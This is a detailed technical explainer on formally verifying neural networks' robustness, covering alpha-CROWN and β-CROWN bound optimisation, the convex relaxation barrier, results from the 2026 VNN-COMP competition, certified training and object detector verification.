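The optimisation starts at CROWN's choice, α = 1, where L is −0.1. The derivative there is −0.5, so a smaller α gives a higher bound. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves α to 0.75 and the bound to 0.025. The bound is now positive, so the network is certified and the program could stop. A second step moves α to 0.5 and the bound to 0.15, which is the highest value L can take.

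| α | L(α) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (CROWN's rule) | −0.1 | not certified |
| 0.875 (Fast-Lin) | −0.04 | not certified |
| 0.75 | 0.025 | certified |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | certified |
| 0 | −0.6 | not certified |

Any slope strictly between 0.4 and 0.8 would do. CROWN only ever considers 0 and 1, and both fail.

The derivative here equals the value of z₁ at the input where the linear bound is smallest. For α above 0.5, that input is (−1, −1), where z₁ is −0.5. Because z₁ is negative, a flatter line would be closer to the ReLU, so α should decrease. For α below 0.5, the input is (1, −1), where z₁ is 1.5 and a steeper line would be closer, so α should increase. The best α is therefore 0.5, where the bound no longer depends on x₁ and equals x₂ + 1.15.

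L has a corner at this point, with slope 1.5 on the left and −0.5 on the right. A program that uses the average slope, 0.5, as the derivative would step back to α = 0.75 and get a worse bound. This does no harm if the program keeps the best bound it has found.

### Separate slopes for separate questions

The best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. Suppose the small network had a second wrong class, with the margin g = ReLU(z₁) + 0.1. This margin is never below 0.1, so the second class can't win either. The lower line gives g ≥ αz₁ + 0.1, whose minimum is 0.1 − 0.5α. This is positive only if α is below 0.2, while certifying f requires an α between 0.4 and 0.8. No single slope certifies both margins, but α = 0.5 certifies f and α = 0 certifies g.

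Using different lines for the same neuron in different proofs is sound, because each proof is valid independently of the others. A classifier with 43 sign classes can therefore have 42 sets of slopes, one for each wrong class. The lower limit l and upper limit u of every hidden neuron are also bounds, so each can have its own set of slopes.

Lyu and colleagues had already made this point in 2019. Their proof that CROWN matches a linear programming solver assumes one fixed pair of lines per neuron, and their method, FROWN (short for Fastened CROWN), drops that restriction. It bounds each neuron with lines chosen for that neuron alone, and finds them by projected gradient descent. FROWN optimises slopes in nearly the same way as alpha-CROWN, and appeared a year before *Fast and Complete*.

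The table compares FROWN with CROWN and with a linear programme that may use two lower lines per ReLU, or up to three lines on each side of a sigmoid. It gives the average certified ε for ℓ∞ balls and the time per image or sample on one processor. The motor networks diagnose faults in electric drives and have 20 neurons per layer.

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear programme | FROWN time | Programme time |
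|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor, 12 layers, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| Motor, 12 layers, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 s | 153 s |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| Digits, 7 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | none in 10,000 s | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

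On the ReLU networks, FROWN achieves most of the solver's improvement in much less time. On the sigmoid network it does better than the solver, probably because it can adjust the tangent continuously while the solver chooses from only a few lines.

The gain from optimisation varies widely. It was 93% for the motor network with sigmoids. On CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 ReLUs per layer, it was between 1% and 9% for ℓ∞ balls, and on one of these networks the average certified radius for another kind of ball fell by 0.6%. In a later study of steering networks, there was almost no gain. Depth seems to matter, since a better slope in an early layer tightens the bounds in later layers, but these experiments cover too few networks to predict the gain for a new one.

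### Optimising the intermediate bounds as well

In a deep network, the pre-activation bounds l and u depend on the slopes in earlier layers. A program can hold l and u fixed and optimise only the final bound, or it can recompute them at every step and optimise them together with the final bound. Xu and colleagues chose joint optimisation, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN still uses it.

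Suppose f in the two-neuron network were the input to another ReLU instead of the final margin. With CROWN's slopes, its pre-activation bounds would be −0.1 and 5.15, so the new neuron would be unstable and need a relaxation. Using α = 0.5 to compute the lower bound l raises it to 0.15. The neuron is then always active, so its output equals its input and it adds no relaxation error.

This is also how alpha-CROWN can beat a linear programming solver. For each unstable ReLU, the usual linear programme keeps the upper line and both natural lower lines, 0 and z. It is called the triangle relaxation because the three lines form a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The line αz is a weighted average of the two lower lines, with weight α on z and 1 − α on 0. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing these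 weights amounts to choosing variables in the dual of the linear programme. The best slopes therefore give exactly the solver's answer if both methods use the same l and u. On the two-neuron network, the solver also returns 0.15.

However, a solver needs l and u as fixed numbers, because as variables they would multiply other variables in the upper line and the problem would no longer be linear. A solver that started with l = −0.1 for the extra neuron would keep an upper line about 0.1 too high at an input of 0.15, however long it ran. Joint optimisation removes this error because the gradient of the final bound includes the effect of each slope on l and u.

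Xu and colleagues plotted one such case. With CROWN's rule for the slopes, the certified bound was far below the linear programme's, which used intermediate bounds computed with the unoptimised slopes. Optimising the slopes soon raised the certified bound above the linear programme's. When they gave the solver the improved intermediate bounds, its bound was again slightly higher. The advantage over solvers therefore comes from the better l and u. It applies to solvers as people normally use them, since solving a linear programme for every hidden neuron takes too long on most networks.

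Joint optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best slopes. Lyu and colleagues proved that the problem is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, so gradient ascent can stop at slopes that are only locally best, although the bound they give is still valid.

### The experiments in *Fast and Complete*

Xu and colleagues wanted faster bounds for branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounds each. A search may need thousands of bounds, and at the time most verifiers of this kind solved a linear programme for each one. Xu and colleagues asked whether a quicker, usually looser method could replace the solver.

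The tests used three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to be robust: Base with 3,172 ReLUs, Wide with 6,244 and Deep with 3,756. For each query, the verifier had to determine whether one particular wrong class could outscore the correct class anywhere in an ℓ∞ ball. The Base queries fell into three groups by how long BaBSR, an established verifier based on linear programming, had taken on them. Each method had an hour and one CPU core per query, and those that could use a GPU also had one.

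The table shows the average time per query in seconds. "Batched" means the program bounds hundreds of subproblems at once on the graphics card.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programmes) | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, batched | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
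| Optimised slopes, batched | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

In the second row, running CROWN with fixed slopes on fast hardware was slightly slower than the solver, because the bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them. Optimising the slopes without batching was two to ten times faster than BaBSR, and optimising them with batching was 4.5 to 44 times faster.

On the easy queries, the full method took 12 seconds on average, while BaBSR took almost nine minutes. The full method processed more subproblems, about 2,600 compared with BaBSR's 585, but bounded each one about 200 times faster. On Deep, BaBSR ran out of time on 54.0% of queries and the full method on 1.6%.

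Some of the speedup came from the graphics card, which BaBSR couldn't use. A fairer comparison is with a verifier based on Lagrangian decomposition, another way of bounding the relaxed problem, which also ran on the card. It was almost as fast on Base and slightly faster on the hard queries (628 seconds against 634), but on Deep it took 230 seconds against 82. The advantage over the best competitor was therefore much smaller than a factor of 44. The networks are small by today's standards, and the experiment matters mainly because it changed how verifiers compute bounds.

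### The cost in time and memory

With joint optimisation, each step repeats CROWN's whole computation, including the backward passes for every hidden layer, and then differentiates through it. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the original problem and up to 10 for each subproblem, stopping early once the bound was positive. At the speed of the 2018 experiments, 100 steps on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network would take 28 minutes per image, even without computing the gradients. Alpha-CROWN is practical because a graphics card does these matrix multiplications far faster. If l and u stay fixed, a step needs only the backward pass from the margin, so it takes much less computation.

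Memory is the other constraint, because differentiating the bound requires storing the intermediate results of each backward pass. The slopes also take space, especially when every question has its own. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, all of them unstable, a single shared set has 3,000 slopes. If every lower and upper limit in the hidden layers has its own set, the second layer needs 1,000 slopes for each of its 2,000 limits and the third needs 2,000 slopes for each of its 2,000 limits, for a total of six million. Convolutional layers need fewer, because each neuron depends on only a small part of the layer before it.

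There are compromises between these extremes. For their largest networks, Lyu and colleagues let groups of neurons share an optimisation, which saves time but can loosen the bounds. Xu and colleagues limited their program to 12,000 open subproblems because their graphics card had limited memory.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes can't close the whole gap. On the two-neuron network, the best bound is 0.15, while the true minimum is 0.9. The relaxed problem has its minimum at the input (−0.5, −1), where z₂ and the ReLU's output are both 0.5 but the ReLU's upper line has the value 1.25. This difference of 0.75 is the entire remaining error, and no choice of α affects it.

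Salman and colleagues showed that the problem is general. CROWN, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly and several methods derived from dual problems all enclose each activation function separately in a convex region. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the smallest such region is the triangle. No such method can therefore give a better bound than the linear programme with a triangle around every unstable neuron, provided that l and u also come from linear programmes of this kind. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and Alpha-CROWN can only approach it, even with joint optimisation.

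To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, they computed it by solving linear programmes for every hidden neuron and every image, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives bounds on the robust error of a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained in three ways. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or that an attacker can make it get wrong. The exact solver had an hour per problem and did not always finish, so its figure is also an upper bound.

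| Training | ε | Attack finds at least | Exact solver: at most | Barrier: at most | Fast method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The fast method is Wong and Kolter's, which is close to Fast-Lin. Moving from this method to the barrier lowers the error bound by about ten percentage points on the first two networks, but most of the gap between the bound and the error found by the attack remains.

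The exact solver shows that the networks are robust on many of the images, so the attack did not miss adversarial examples there. On the network trained against PGD, the solver proved about 27% more of the test set safe than the barrier allows. No method that relaxes one activation at a time can prove those additional images safe without splitting.

In a second experiment, on ten images per dataset, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε they could certify. On digit networks with ordinary or PGD-based training, this ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which an attack succeeded. For networks trained to be verifiable, it was less than 1.5 times smaller. They concluded that the barrier matters less when the network can be trained to suit the verifier.

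### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies only to methods that relax each activation separately and do not split the problem into cases. Splitting unstable neurons into their on and off cases avoids it. Wang and colleagues report that a search over these cases, even when stopped early, verifies more images than several verifiers designed to break the barrier with tighter relaxations.

Another way is to keep more information about where a neuron's input comes from. The triangle for z₂ uses only the fact that z₂ lies between −2 and 2. But z₂ is x₁ − x₂, and x₂ is never below −1, so z₂ is at most x₁ + 1. Since x₁ + 1 is never negative either, ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + 1. With this upper bound and the lower line z₁, the margin satisfies

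f ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 1.5) − (x₁ + 1) + 1.4 = x₂ + 1.9 ≥ 0.9

which is the exact minimum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this idea in general, by relaxing each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. A neuron with many inputs has exponentially many inequalities of this type, so the method has to search for the useful ones. In experiments on standard benchmark networks, its fast version gave better results than the best possible method behind the barrier.

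Semidefinite programming also models how the neurons in a layer vary together. It optimises over matrices instead of lists of numbers, which gives tight bounds but needs about n² variables for a layer of n neurons and time that grows with n³. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for such verifiers at roughly 10,000 neurons, and uses the theory of semidefinite programming to derive a better linear bound for one important case, the ℓ2 ball.

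An ℓ2 ball of radius ρ contains every input whose straight-line distance from the original is at most ρ. One value may change by ρ only if all the others stay the same. Alpha-CROWN drops this restriction when it draws its lines, because it uses a separate interval for each neuron, as if the ball were a box. For an input with n values, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 52 times as far for an image with 2,700 values.

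For example, suppose the inputs to 100 ReLUs lie in an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 around zero, and we want an upper bound on the sum of the outputs. The true maximum is 10, reached when every input is 0.1. Each input alone ranges from −1 to 1, so each ReLU has the upper line 0.5z + 0.5. Over the ball, the sloped terms add up to at most 5 and the constants add up to 50, so the bound is 55. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes but recomputes the constant for all 100 neurons together. The difference between ReLU(z) and 0.5z is 0.5|z|, and the absolute values of the inputs add up to at most 10 in this ball. A total constant of 5 is enough, so the bound becomes 10, which is exact.

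In general the new constant depends on one extra variable per layer, which the program optimises by gradient ascent along with the slopes. Chiu and colleagues prove that the new constant can reduce the error by a factor of up to √n. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, which is too large for ordinary semidefinite programming. Alpha-CROWN verified 2.5% of the images, while SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. A much cruder method, which multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, verified 47.5% almost instantly, so alpha-CROWN's result is a poor measure of the network's robustness. For an ℓ∞ ball the box is the perturbation set itself, so this particular loss of tightness does not arise.

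## From a bound to a verdict: the α,β-CROWN verifier

Alpha-CROWN's bound on the two-neuron network stayed at 0.15 because of the upper line over ReLU(z₂). α,β-CROWN can remove that line by splitting the problem into two cases, one for inputs where z₂ is at least zero and one for inputs where z₂ is negative.

In the first half ReLU(z₂) is simply z₂. With the lower line z₁ for the other neuron,

f ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 1.4 = 2x₂ + 2.9 ≥ 0.9

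In the second half ReLU(z₂) is 0. With α = 0, the lower line for z₁ is also 0, so f ≥ 1.4.

Every input lies in one of the two halves, so f never falls below 0.9, the smaller of the two bounds. One split gives the exact minimum, even though z₁ is still unstable in both halves.

This is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of undecided subproblems and computes a lower bound for each. It drops those with a positive bound and splits the others on another unstable neuron. If the list becomes empty, the property is true. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear on it and the verifier can compute the minimum exactly. If that minimum is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the search always ends given enough time, which makes the method complete. If the search stops early, the lowest bound among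 the subproblems is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

For this network, alpha-CROWN's bound of 0.15 is already a proof, so a real program would stop before splitting. If the constant in f were 1.0 instead of 1.4, every bound would drop by 0.4. Alpha-CROWN would then give a bound of only −0.25, while the two halves would give 0.5 and 1.0.

### How β-CROWN uses a split

Splitting on z₁ first works less well. In the half where z₁ is at least zero, ReLU(z₁) equals z₁, but ReLU(z₂) still needs its upper line. The bound is therefore the linear function that CROWN found for the whole problem:

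f ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.9

Its minimum over the square is −0.1, at (−1, −1). That input isn't in this half, because z₁ is −0.5 there. CROWN can't exclude the input, since it always minimises over the full perturbation set. Older verifiers passed the condition z₁ ≥ 0 to a linear programming solver, which was slow.

β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, builds the condition into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier. It subtracts βz₁ from the linear function, where β is any number that is not negative. Wherever z₁ is at least zero, this can only lower the function, so the result is still a valid lower bound on f in this half. Wherever z₁ is negative, it raises the function, so the excluded inputs matter less. The program can then minimise over the whole square as before:

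f ≥ (0.5 − β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂ + 1.9 − 1.5β

The minimum is −0.1 with β = 0 and 0.15 with β = 0.5. For the half where z₁ is negative, the program adds βz₁ instead of subtracting it.

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, as does every α between 0 and 1, so gradient ascent can adjust both together. The extra computation is small because the backward pass already has a coefficient for z₁, and the multiplier only changes it from 1 to 1 − β.

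The multipliers can also tighten the pre-activation bounds. In the half where z₁ is negative, x₁ + x₂ is below −1.5, so z₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Without the split condition, a program would use the range from −2 to 2. With the narrower range, the upper line for ReLU(z₂) is 0.5z₂ + 0.25, and the bound on f in this half rises from 0.15 to 0.9.

A third benefit is that β-CROWN can discard subproblems that contain no inputs. Suppose the network had another neuron, z₃ = x₁ + x₂. Then z₁ = z₃ + 1.5, so z₁ can't be negative while z₃ is positive. CROWN would not detect this and might keep splitting the empty case. β-CROWN, using the same multiplier β for both conditions, adds βz₁ − βz₃ = 1.5β to the bound. That term grows without limit as β increases, so the bound soon becomes positive and the program drops the case.

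Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to a thousand times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programming on a common set of CIFAR-10 problems. As in the earlier comparison with BaBSR, part of the speedup comes from graphics cards, which the linear programming solvers could not use.

### Which neuron to split

On the small network, splitting z₂ alone gives the exact answer. Splitting z₁ leaves one half with a bound of 0.15, no better than alpha-CROWN without any split, and that half then needs a second split on z₂. A camera network may have thousands of unstable neurons that could be split, and a poor choice doubles the number of subproblems while barely improving the bounds.

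Wang and colleagues tested two rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching starts from the same estimates, then computes actual bounds for the few best candidates and picks the best. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to make the choice. None of these rules can make a proof invalid, so they only affect how long the search takes.

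### Cutting planes and smooth activation functions

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can pass the whole problem to a commercial solver as a mixed integer program. Each unstable neuron gets a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and alpha-CROWN supplies the limits l and u. Solvers for such programs have long relied on cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed problem violate. The inequality ReLU(z₂) ≤ x₁ + 1, which gave the exact minimum of the two-neuron network without any split, is a cutting plane.

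GCP-CROWN (general cutting planes) brings these inequalities into bound propagation. Each inequality gets its own multiplier, which the verifier optimises in the same way as β. BICCOS derives useful inequalities from subproblems the search has already settled. Suppose the verifier has settled a subproblem in which neurons A, B and C are all on, and the proof didn't need C to be fixed. Then no counterexample has both A and B on, so any counterexample must satisfy s_A + s_B ≤ 1. The verifier can use this inequality everywhere else in the search, including where C is off.

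GenBaB extends branching to functions other than the ReLU. A tanh neuron has no on and off states, so the program splits its input interval at some point and draws new lines on each piece. For a tanh between −1 and 2, CROWN's upper line is up to 0.72 too high. After a split at zero, with a tangent at 1 for the right-hand piece, the error is at most 0.34. More splits can shrink the error but never remove it, because a tanh, unlike a ReLU, never becomes exactly linear.

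### Splitting the input instead

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set. Cutting the square at x₁ = 0 and optimising the slopes gives a bound of 0.57 on each half, above 0.15. Each half is still a box, so the program needs no multipliers, and smaller boxes narrow the pre-activation bounds in every layer. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* recommends this approach for control problems, where a system may have only a few state variables. A graphics card can bound tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once.

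Splitting input ranges does not suit an image whose pixels can all change independently, since halving a few ranges barely helps and halving all 2,700 in a small colour image would create 2²⁷⁰⁰ boxes. A hidden neuron combines many pixels, so fixing its sign divides the set of images along a direction that matters to the network. Splitting neurons is therefore usually better for images under an ℓ∞ perturbation. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, also splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. When an image depends on only one or two numbers, such as the camera angle, the verifier can split the ranges of those numbers instead, however many pixels the image has.

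In 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which helps with both kinds of splitting. It removes parts of a subproblem that a bound has already settled and tightens the intermediate bounds on the rest (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The small network shows why this can work well. CROWN's first lower bound on f, 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.9, is positive on most of the square, and f must be positive wherever the bound is. Any counterexample would have to lie in the corner where x₁ is below −0.8 and x₂ is below −0.93, which is about 0.3% of the square. In that corner z₁ is always negative and z₂ never exceeds 0.2, so f is at least 1.2, and two runs of ordinary CROWN, with no optimised slopes, have proved the network robust. For one family of control problems, the developers say the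 method cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the best available comparison of these programs, because the organisers run all of them on rented machines of equal cost. The participating teams vote on the benchmarks, which are sets of related queries. Benchmarks with support from at least half the teams enter the regular track, which had 24 in 2026. The time limits for the queries in one benchmark normally total no more than six hours. Solving a query well before its time limit earns no extra points.

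The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others receive a proportion of that, so the highest possible total is 2,400. Ladner and colleagues list 13 entries. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that finished ninth.

| Tool | Score | Verified | Falsified | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
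| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94%. That figure is somewhat flattering, since 1,080 of the queries concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it solved them all. On everything else the rate was 91%. Its developers also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, alone or with colleagues, although Vibecheck beat them on two of those seven. Teams may tune their programs for each benchmark, so someone who downloads α,β-CROWN and runs it with default settings on a new network may get worse results. The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

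SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It attacks the network with PGD, then runs CROWN and alpha-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. The attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. The bounds proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On malware classifiers SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121, but on image classifiers for the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset SuperSimple proved none of the 127 that α,β-CROWN proved. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed every query that CROWN could prove by itself, and because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. Still, most of the proofs in the competition seem to need more than a single optimised bound.

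Network size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but left 77 of 200 queries unresolved on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. This involves multiplying and dividing intermediate results, operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU. The perturbations also differ, since some of the VGG-16 queries perturb only a single pixel.

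Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the most unusual entry, Vibecheck, over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI writes the code. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including slope optimisation in the style of alpha-CROWN, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards that its developers think may be new. It finished second, 65 points behind a program that researchers have developed for years, and 39 of those points came from the traffic sign benchmark. Unlike the winner, it received no penalty.

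That result is impressive, but a verifier also has to be right on queries that no competition covers. The organisers caught no wrong answers from Vibecheck on these benchmarks, but this does not prove that its code contains no errors. The same applies to the programs that people wrote by hand.

### How far to trust a verdict

The proofs in the previous sections use exact arithmetic, but computers round. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and libraries add them in different orders. The verifier's rounding errors can therefore push a bound slightly too high, and the network in the car may not compute exactly the function that the verifier analysed. These discrepancies hardly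 matter when the certified bound on the margin is 0.15, but they could matter when it is 0.000001.

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim this floating-point soundness on a CPU, but not on a GPU. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit format makes rounding errors far smaller but does not eliminate them.

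Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Before 2026, the competition allowed a counterexample to break the query's conditions by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can be true for the exact perturbation set but false for a slightly larger one, so one tool could prove it, another could refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the perturbation set. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of a standard library, ONNX Runtime, on a fixed type of machine. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts in full and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't overrule other tools. The organisers acknowledge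 that ONNX Runtime also rounds, so the closest cases are still decided by convention.

Programming errors are a greater worry than rounding, because a false proof on the hardest queries may go undetected if nobody finds a counterexample. In the 2026 results, ACT, a tool from Sydney that finished tenth, reported all 200 vision transformer queries as verified, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false, and the scores can't settle which. The benchmark's designers had removed every image on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On a different benchmark, the organisers penalised seven of ACT's answers.

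SoundnessBench's planted counterexamples can reveal such errors. For the 2026 competition, the α,β-CROWN team submitted a benchmark of this kind with 60 queries on two networks. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, and both verified 14 other properties. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

α,β-CROWN's only penalty in the regular track came on this benchmark, which its own developers had designed. It cost 150 points and reduced the score there from 100 to 83. The organisers count wrong results and missing counterexamples together, so the penalty by itself doesn't show that the program claimed a false proof. For someone certifying a car the distinction matters a great deal. A failed counterexample wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof lets a vulnerable network through.

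The organisers hope eventually to require a proof for every verified property, which a much smaller program could check step by step. Users would then have to trust only the checker, not the hundreds of optimisations in a modern verifier. Until then, running two independently written verifiers on the same query is a sensible precaution, though it offers less protection if both compute their bounds with the same library.

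### Training networks that are easier to verify

A manufacturer that can retrain its network can also use certified training. For each training image, this method computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set and adjusts the weights to increase that bound, whereas ordinary training increases the margin on the image itself.

The two-neuron network has an IBP bound of −0.6, mainly because z₂ can be as large as 2. If training halved both weights of z₂, its range would shrink to [−1, 1] and the IBP bound would rise to 0.4, so IBP, the simplest method, would be enough for a proof. But the network would respond only half as strongly to the difference between x₁ and x₂. If that difference helps to distinguish two classes, accuracy would fall.

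The 2026 competition included six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method of this kind. Its loss is a weighted sum of the loss on adversarial examples and a loss computed from IBP bounds. More weight on the IBP loss generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

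Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the predicted class.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
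| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even protection against changes of two brightness steps noticeably lowers accuracy. At eight steps, DERAIL's limit, the network misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images, an error rate too high for a car's camera network.

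Progress at this radius has been slow. The CNN-7's certified accuracy is about two points higher than that of the best network Xu and colleagues trained in 2020, and part of that gain may come from the stronger verifier. Its standard accuracy is about eleven points higher.

At 2/255 the wide network has a lower certified accuracy in the table than the narrow one, but it may well be more robust and simply harder to verify. α,β-CROWN left 14.33% of the wide network's queries undecided, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. For the narrow network the range is 66.04% to 72.62%.

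How hard a network is to verify depends on how it computes its outputs as well as on what those outputs are. Relusplitter, a program that does the opposite of certified training, demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons are unstable but every output stays the same. On a benchmark of 120 queries that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, while SuperSimple, which can't split, solved 52.

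Certified training doesn't remove the need for a strong verifier, either. Kaulen chose 60 queries on his six networks for the competition, ranging from quick ones to some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The winner solved 38 of them, and SuperSimple proved none.

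## Object detectors under small pixel changes

A sign classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector returns a list of boxes, which can be wrong in several ways. A box may vanish, move or carry the wrong label, or a new box may appear on an empty stretch of road. Before a verifier can prove anything about a detector, someone has to decide which of these changes count as failures and write them as inequalities on the network's outputs.

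The network returns a fixed number of candidate boxes, often thousands, each with its coordinates, a confidence that it contains an object, and a score for each class. Ordinary code then reduces these candidates to the final list. It first drops every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Because a detector usually finds the same car several times, the code then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps only the most confident box among those that overlap heavily.

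Researchers check whether a box is in the right place by comparing it with the true box, drawn by a person or supplied by a simulator. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Researchers commonly accept a box if its IoU is above 0.5.

NMS is hard for a verifier to handle because a small change in its inputs can abruptly change its output. Suppose two candidates for the same pedestrian have confidences of 0.80 and 0.79, and their IoUs with the true box are 0.70 and 0.45. NMS keeps the first. If a perturbation swaps the two confidences, NMS keeps the second, and the IoU of the reported box falls from 0.70 to 0.45 although neither candidate has moved. The proofs described below all avoid NMS, either by stopping at the network's raw outputs or by using networks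 that return only one box.

### Failures as inequalities

*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv et al., 2024) defines three kinds of attack. In a misdetection, no predicted box overlaps a real object enough. In a misclassification, no predicted box has both enough overlap and the right class. In an overdetection, the detector reports a box that matches no real object.

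For a candidate with confidence p and class scores s, the conditions for a correct report of an object of class c are

p − t > 0 (the confidence is above the threshold t)

s_c − s_k > 0 for every wrong class k (the label is right)

I − τU > 0 (the box is in the right place)

Here I is the area of the intersection, U is the area of the union, and τ is the required IoU. The third line comes from multiplying the condition I/U > τ by U to remove the division. A candidate reports the object correctly if all of these numbers are positive, so its margin is the smallest of them. The detector still finds the object if at least one candidate has a positive margin, so the detector's margin is the largest candidate margin.

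Proving that one particular candidate always has a positive margin is sufficient to show that the detector never loses an object, but it is not necessary. Suppose a cyclist stands on the border between two regions of the image, and the perturbation is a single number x between −1 and 1. A candidate on the left has the margin 0.3 + 0.5x and one on the right has 0.3 − 0.5x. Each can fall to −0.2, so neither candidate is guaranteed to detect the cyclist. But one margin rises as the other falls, so their average is always 0.3, and the larger margin is never below that average. A verifier can therefore prove that the detector never loses the cyclist by bounding the average, but not by bounding each margin separately.

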